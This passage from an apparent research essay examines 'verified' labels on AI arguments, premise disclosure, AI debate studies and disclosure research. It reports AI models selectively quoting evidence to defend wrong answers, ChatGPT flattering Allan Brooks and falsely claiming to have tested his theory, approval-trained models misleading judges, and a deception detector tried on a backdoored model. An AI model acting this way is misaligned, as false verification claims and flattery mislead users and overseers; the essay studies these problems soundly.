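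Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of those that came from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a model that was defending the wrong answer. These models often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked about the missing evidence, usually without success. When a model produced none, they couldn't tell whether it was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

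The quotation program has the opposite gap from a proof checker, because it confirms that a premise appears in the source but doesn't test what follows from it. Using both on the same argument wouldn't settle why the pilot turned around, because the argument would still need the premise that shaking hands show fear. That premise isn't a quotation, and Lean can't establish it.

In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to quote the passage about the engines, which probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. Most errors in debates happened because the model arguing for the right answer chose poor quotations.

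The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having each one write 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another AI rated most likely to persuade the judge. Arguments selected this way contained more verified quotations on average. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that selecting for persuasiveness can increase the use of a verified label. It doesn't show that the label itself was persuasive, because verified quotations are also better evidence, and the judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

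With AI judges, more persuasive models led to more accurate judgments in debates, where they had an opponent, and less accurate ones in consultancies, where they did not. Asking a chatbot a question is more like consultancy, since no second model is looking for the missing passage. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told each consultant which answer to defend, while an ordinary chatbot can choose the answer it finds best supported. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that others have criticized this sort of consultancy as a benchmark.

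Later work on debate has moved beyond short stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but its test does not support this claim (p = 1.0).

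*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce training rewards. If a critic argues against each answer before the judge scores it, an answer with a doubtful premise might no longer get a high score. The paper also cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did best of several supervision methods, though all of them worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

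### Does formal presentation win approval?

The evidence is weakest for the condition that formal presentation raises approval. In Eriksson's experiment, adding an irrelevant equation raised ratings of research only slightly, and the "verified" label on FinBot did not raise trust. Neither experiment used an AI's argument for a disputed conclusion, and none of the experiments on AI persuasion varied formal presentation while keeping the claims the same.

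Formal presentation could also lower ratings. A chatbot's users may find a Lean proof tedious, and training on their ratings would then produce fewer proofs. A short statement that the answer has been "formally verified" takes no effort to read, so it might survive training even when the proof does not. This is only a guess, but an experiment could test it by measuring, before and after training a model on ratings, how often it claims to have checked something.

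Whoever ran it would also need to know how often those claims were true. If a model learns to call a proof checker before answering and reports the result accurately, training on approval has made it more useful. The hypothesis predicts a worse outcome, in which claims of verification become more common but the premises don't improve.

### A discovery that a chatbot confirmed

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. By the end of the month he had spent nearly 300 hours talking to it and believed he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. Hill and Freedman's *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), an investigation for *The New York Times*, reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time.

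The chatbot also claimed to have tested the theory. According to Futurism, it offered Brooks "proof" by saying that it had broken through "high-level inscription", presumably meaning encryption. It hadn't, but the claim suggested, as a "verified" label does, that something outside the conversation had confirmed the theory.

Brooks called the theory "chronoarithmics". When he once misspelled it as "chromoarithmics", ChatGPT switched to the new name without comment. Anyone checking the work against a fixed set of definitions would probably have noticed the change.

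Brooks warned everyone he could, including cybersecurity agencies, and his health, work and family life suffered. He stopped believing in the theory only after he consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot. He has since sued OpenAI. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports his claim that the company's product caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

Brooks tried to check the theory by repeatedly asking whether it was real, but he mostly asked the system that had helped him invent it, so the answers were not independent evidence. The act of asking can also affect a chatbot's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?", which adds no new information, changed models' answers in 4% to 11% of cases. Gemini was at least a separate system that had not spent three weeks developing the theory, but Brooks was still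 taking a chatbot's word for it.

In Brooks's case, false mathematics and false claims of testing were part of a very harmful conversation. We can't tell how much they contributed, because the chatbot also praised and reassured him for three weeks, and flattery about a business plan might have had the same effect. He also never saw a proof checker's result, so his case is evidence about invented checks, not about real checks of arguments with doubtful premises.

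### Error, flattery or deceit?

A chatbot can make a false claim of verification by mistake. It may have learned that mathematical discussions often include reports of successful tests, and produce one because it fits. It can also make the claim as a form of flattery, because its answers shift toward what the user seems to want. The claim would be deceitful only if the system represented it as false and made it to get someone to believe it.

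Researchers can separate error from flattery by changing what the user appears to believe. A chatbot that approves a broken theory whether the user presents it as their own or as a rival's is probably making a mistake, while approval only when the theory is the user's own suggests flattery. Deceit is much harder to establish, because a transcript shows what a system wrote but not what it internally represented as true.

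Both error and flattery could explain what happened to Brooks. According to Longreads' summary of the *Times* investigation (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have wandered into absurd territory, which is a kind of error. As for flattery, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to one of its models in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. Brooks's conversation took place the following month, so if flattery was the cause, withdrawing the update had not solved the problem. These accounts do not establish that ChatGPT was trying to deceive him.

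Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior in their experiment "unintended", meaning only that the developers didn't intend it. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. Those models may have had no deceptive aim, or they may have had one that looked different in their internal activity. The experiment doesn't show which, but the judges approved the wrong answers in either case.

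A company that calls its chatbot's conclusion "verified" when nobody has checked anything is lying, and a reader can expose the lie by asking for the proof and running it. A company is harder to object to if it publishes a valid proof and accurately reports that Lean accepted it, knowing that most readers will think the label also covers the premises, because every statement it makes is true. A system trained on those readers' approval could learn to give the same answer without knowing anything about them.

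## What should be disclosed about premises, and would readers use it?

The Lean proof that hospitals should adopt the blood pressure drug depends on a sweeping rule that the translator added. Whoever publishes the proof could attach the single word "Verified". They could also attach a *premise disclosure*, which tells readers which assumptions a checked conclusion rests on and what support each one has. For this proof it might read:

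> Lean confirmed that if premises 1 and 2 are both true, hospitals should adopt this drug. Lean did not test whether either premise is true. The speaker stated premise 1, that this drug lowers blood pressure, relying on one trial. The translation software added premise 2, that hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure, and nobody has offered any support for it. The conclusion does not follow if either premise is removed. The formal version leaves out the speaker's words "in the trial" and the trial report's finding that a tenth of the patients fainted.

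The label "verified" doesn't give a doctor who doubts the conclusion a specific claim to dispute. The disclosure points her to premise 2, which she can reject in seconds if she knows of a drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the kidneys. The last paragraph gives her two more things to consider.

She can't tell from the disclosure whether the drug is worth adopting. The disclosure also wouldn't reveal that the trial's blood pressure monitors were faulty, because it names the source of premise 1 without showing that it is reliable.

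### How to produce each part

Lean's axiom listing would be empty for this proof because both premises are hypotheses, so a disclosure tool would also have to copy the hypotheses from the theorem's statement. Copying them is easy, but it would miss any assumption the author has hidden in a definition, as with the "successful" drug. To show those assumptions, the tool would have to expand every definition the author wrote, which could turn a two-line list into several pages.

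The next step is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAAR that does this. A language model rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, then translates the list into logical formulas. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The model then translates the formulas back into English and checks the result against the original argument. If either test fails, the system tries again. GAAR outputs the English translated from the formulas rather than the model's first list. A disclosure should do the same, because that text is closest to what the solver tested.

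Back-translation can also hide a mistake. A model that has read the speaker's argument might see the symbol `LoweredBP` and write "lowered blood pressure in the trial", restoring words that the formula lacks. This would be less likely if the model saw only the formulas and a list of what each symbol means.

Someone also has to work out which premises the speaker stated and which are unstated but necessary for the argument. Philosophers call this *argument reconstruction*. Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to build a collection of examples. The table shows some of the arguments' sources, with counts produced by the system itself.

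| Source of the arguments | Average words | Average premises | Share left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters' handbook, 1950 edition | 43 | 5.6 | 47% |
| Debaters' handbook, 2010 edition | 84 | 5.8 | 52% |
| *New York Times* debate column | 398 | 8.1 | 42% |
| Written by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 333 | 9.1 | 38% |
| Whole collection | 269 | 8.2 | 41% |

If these counts are roughly right, a typical disclosure would list about three unstated premises. Arguments written by language models had somewhat fewer unstated premises than those written by people.

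### What should the missing premise say?

Many everyday arguments offer evidence that makes a conclusion likely and aren't meant to be valid. GAAR makes such an argument valid by adding a premise to the effect that if the original premises are true, then the conclusion is true. For the drug, the added premise would be "If this drug lowered blood pressure in the trial, hospitals should adopt it."

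If the trial result A and an added premise P together imply the conclusion C, then P alone implies "if A, then C". So "if A, then C" is at least as probable as any P that would make the argument valid, including the rule about all drugs.

But the conditional gives the reader little to think about. It is false only if the trial result is true and the conclusion is false, so a reader who is certain of the trial result must give the conditional the same probability as the conclusion. Asking whether she accepts it is then the same as asking whether hospitals should adopt the drug. The sweeping rule claims more than the speaker needs, but the reader can test it against other drugs. A disclosure could include both, giving the conditional as what the speaker is committed to and the rule as what the proof used.

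A reconstruction can be valid and still misrepresent the speaker. Ryu and colleagues tested AAR, an earlier system built for reviews of AI conference papers, on general arguments, and all its reconstructions were valid. But when a language model compared them with GAAR's, it judged AAR's more faithful only 21.4% of the time, excluding ties. GAAR had almost no advantage in faithfulness over GPT-5.2 prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting, whose reconstructions were judged more faithful in 48.8% of comparisons. However, about a fifth of GPT-5.2's reconstructions were invalid. The judge was the same model that ran GAAR, so it may have favored its own work, though in a human evaluation 89.5% of its judgments of this kind were accurate.

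Careless disclosure can make an argument look worse or better than it is. One error Ryu and colleagues describe is turning "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "All medicines reduce cold symptoms". A disclosure with this error would invite readers to reject something the speaker never claimed.

GAAR also checks for fallacies before it starts. If an argument has a formal fallacy, such as "If it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing", the system leaves it invalid instead of adding a premise to make it valid. A disclosure tool needs a similar option, or it will add premises to fix every fallacious argument it receives.

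### Which premises does the conclusion need?

A program can remove one premise at a time and test whether the conclusion still follows. This works for the drug argument, but it can go badly wrong when premises overlap. Suppose the list also contained the conclusion, "Hospitals should adopt this drug", as a premise. The conclusion would still follow without that premise, because the trial result and the sweeping rule together imply it. It would also follow without the trial result or without the rule, because the added premise repeats it. The program would therefore report that each premise is unnecessary on its own.

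It would be better to list every set of premises that proves the conclusion and contains no unneeded premise. This example has two such sets. One contains the trial result and the rule, and the other contains only "Hospitals should adopt this drug", which makes the circularity plain. The search takes longer because n premises have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 256 for eight premises and more than a billion for thirty.

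These tests can also mislead. If the premises contradict each other, the program may report that the conclusion needs all of them, as it would for the bridge that both passed and did not pass inspection. Detecting this requires a separate test for contradictions. After a premise is removed, an automatic prover may also fail to find a proof that exists. To be sure that the conclusion no longer follows, the program has to find a possible situation in which the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false.

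GAAR uses a solver to delete any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses, and its instructions treat rhetorical and repeated statements as clutter. This shortens the list, but it could remove the sentence about fainting, which no proof that hospitals should adopt the drug would use. A disclosure should therefore include a separate list of whatever the translator or the solver dropped. A person should probably compare that list with the source, because Xu and colleagues' automatic check for omissions performed poorly.

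### Does telling people where a claim came from change their minds?

Ryu and colleagues found that training small language models on reconstructions improved their scores on most of seven critical thinking tasks. They didn't test whether reading a reconstruction helps people. Most of the evidence on human readers concerns other kinds of disclosure, so it applies to premises only by analogy.

A premise disclosure would show readers which statements came from software. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a simpler label of this kind. They showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about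 the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it had no clear effect on how far they changed their minds. The estimated difference compared with no label was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was.

This may have been a sensible response. Readers could not tell from the label whether the argument was good, and those who found the evidence convincing had no strong reason to reject it just because a machine had collected it. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people held firm views. The result suggests that telling readers "the translation software added this" may have little effect on its own. Telling them that nobody has offered any support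 for the premise could have more effect, because that concerns the premise's merits.

### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation gives the full results. Some of the 147 students acted as estimators and the rest as advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

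| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

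Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who read the warning moved further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more to counter the distrust they expected, or may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

The harm to estimators is less clear than the change in the advice. Students generally undervalued the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them toward the truth. After disclosure their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more spread out. Cain acknowledged this problem and designed a second study, about house prices, to avoid it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a later paper by the same researchers, studies both explanations for the exaggeration.

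An author who has to disclose added premises might likewise feel free to add bolder ones, since readers have been warned. But the estimators were told only that the adviser had a motive to exaggerate, and they had to guess by how much. The drug disclosure gives readers more to go on because it shows them the doubtful premise itself, which they can then examine.

Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Bias fell when advisers had a reputation to protect, when the people they advised could punish them, and when professional norms required them to put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Some advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value and still gave a figure outside it, whereas real advisers can usually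 say that they believed their advice. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the distinction is useful.

It also divides the drug disclosure into two parts. "The speaker stated this" is easy to check against the original, so an author who lies about it risks exposure. "Hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure" is a judgment, and an author can always claim to hold it sincerely. If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure will do more to keep authors honest about where premises came from than about whether those premises are plausible.

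Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarizes studies of laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. In states that required the disclosures to be posted publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

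### What an unmarked premise seems to say

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason not to limit a disclosure to the premises that someone has found doubtful. When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that those without warnings have passed a check.

This can be perfectly rational. Suppose that a headline has probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines, make no mistakes and put a warning on every false one they find. A headline without a warning is then true with probability

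p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

If p and c are both one half, this comes to two thirds, so the missing warning has raised the probability from 50% to 67%. If the fact-checkers also mark headlines they find to be true, an unmarked headline is one they haven't examined, and its probability goes back to 50%. A fuller model by Pennycook and colleagues, which allows for mistakes, gives the same pattern.

In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, the effect was tiny. People rated the accuracy of false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.187 with a warning, 0.220 when no headlines had warnings, and 0.229 when only other headlines had warnings. The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp, and 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the results for false headlines.

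| What participants saw | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| This headline stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| This headline unstamped, others stamped "FALSE" | 36.2% |
| This headline unstamped, others stamped "FALSE" or "TRUE" | 26.9% |

When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought unstamped headlines had been checked and found true, compared with 16.0% when there were also "TRUE" stamps. The sharing decisions were hypothetical, and the result may not apply to premises, which are parts of an argument rather than self-contained claims like headlines. Still, a disclosure should give every premise a status, including "nobody has checked this", because this takes little effort and readers then don't have to guess what a blank means.

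### Making readers judge the premises first

A warning may come too late if the reader already has the answer in mind. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, some that it came from someone trying to push it down, and some that it was random. The figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

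*Cognitive forcing* makes people think for themselves, for instance by withholding an AI's answer until they have tried to solve the problem. According to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), this reduced over-reliance on an AI's recommendations significantly more than explaining the recommendations did.

A verified argument could be presented the same way. Before showing the conclusion or mentioning Lean, a program would have the reader estimate the probability of each premise. Suppose she gives 0.95 to the trial result and 0.4 to the sweeping rule. Their uncertainties add up to 0.65, so by Adams's bound the argument guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0.35. The program could show her that figure next to the message that Lean has accepted the proof. This proposal extrapolates from the research on AI recommendations and would need its own test.

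Cognitive forcing also has drawbacks. *To Trust or to Think* reports a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited disproportionately, though they may need the help least. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would also have a reason to remove the questions, even if they improved users' judgment.

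### Objections

Readers may not read a long list of premises, and lists grow quickly. In the 1950 debaters' handbook, arguments of about 43 words produced between five and six premises each. One remedy is to start with the unsupported premises the conclusion depends on and collapse the rest. But whoever decides what to collapse controls what most people see, and readers may assume a collapsed premise is safe. The headline should at least give the number of unsupported premises.

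In *Verification Without Distrust*, 67% of frequent chatbot users said they double-check information before acting on it, and 68% said they always verify factual content. Most were young, and many studied computing or engineering. Checking would help them more with premise 1 of the drug argument, which they could look up, than with premise 2, which they would have to think about.

People's accounts of their own checking may not be very informative. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. Just over half described running the code to see whether it worked, and 3% mentioned automated tests. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to how they said they had done it. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Readers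 may be equally poor judges of whether they have considered the premises.

Another objection is that a disclosure can itself look rigorous. A numbered list with sources resembles good scholarship. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. The FinBot label made people feel they understood the product better, despite a statement of what the proof didn't cover.

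This is a serious worry, and only an experiment can settle it. Researchers could show readers one argument that relies on a plausible rule and another that relies on an implausible one, each with and without a disclosure. If the disclosure helps, it should lower confidence mainly in the argument with the implausible rule. If it raises confidence in both, readers are treating the disclosure as a sign of rigor instead of using what it says.

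The discloser also chooses how to word a premise. "Hospitals should adopt any drug that lowers blood pressure" sounds reckless, while "Hospitals should use treatments that work" sounds like common sense, and a careless reader might accept it as a paraphrase. The wording can also be too vague to be useful. Cain quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab stating that the firm, its employees or its clients "may have" positions in the securities it discusses, which tells an investor almost nothing because it covers almost every possibility. The equivalent for a proof would be "This result may depend on assumptions." Fixed templates and a link from each English premise to its formula would limit both problems, but few readers could check the English against the formula.

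### Who should write the disclosure?

A system that translates an argument can disclose the argument's premises within seconds for every answer. But it may repeat its own mistakes. If it overlooked the words "in the trial" when it wrote the formula, it may well overlook them again when it lists what the formula leaves out. Its developer may also prefer a disclosure that doesn't put readers off.

Independence matters much more for some parts of the disclosure than for others. Anyone can rerun Lean and copy out the hypotheses, so it matters little who does. For the back-translation, an outsider who hasn't seen the original could translate the formal statement into English, and someone else could then compare the two texts. Judging the premises takes knowledge of the subject. A doctor would probably ask about kidney damage even if neither the argument nor the trial report mentioned it, and comparing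 texts would not raise that question.

Outside review is slow and uncommon. In O'Brien and colleagues' data, only 2% of the accounts mentioned review by another person. NASA's report on VIPER appeared four years after the designers' claim. A reviewer whom the publisher chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest, like the advisers with the coins. A disclosure by the system can shorten the reviewer's job, provided the reviewer reads the source first and doesn't just tick off the system's list.

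Cain and Banker warn that relying on disclosure can replace efforts to remove the underlying problem. A publisher could disclose the sweeping rule in full and still print "Verified: hospitals should adopt this drug" above it in large type. It would be better to attach the label to what Lean checked: "Verified: if hospitals should adopt every drug that lowers blood pressure, and this drug does, then they should adopt this drug." The result then sounds trivial, and a reader who never opens the premise list can see what it assumes.
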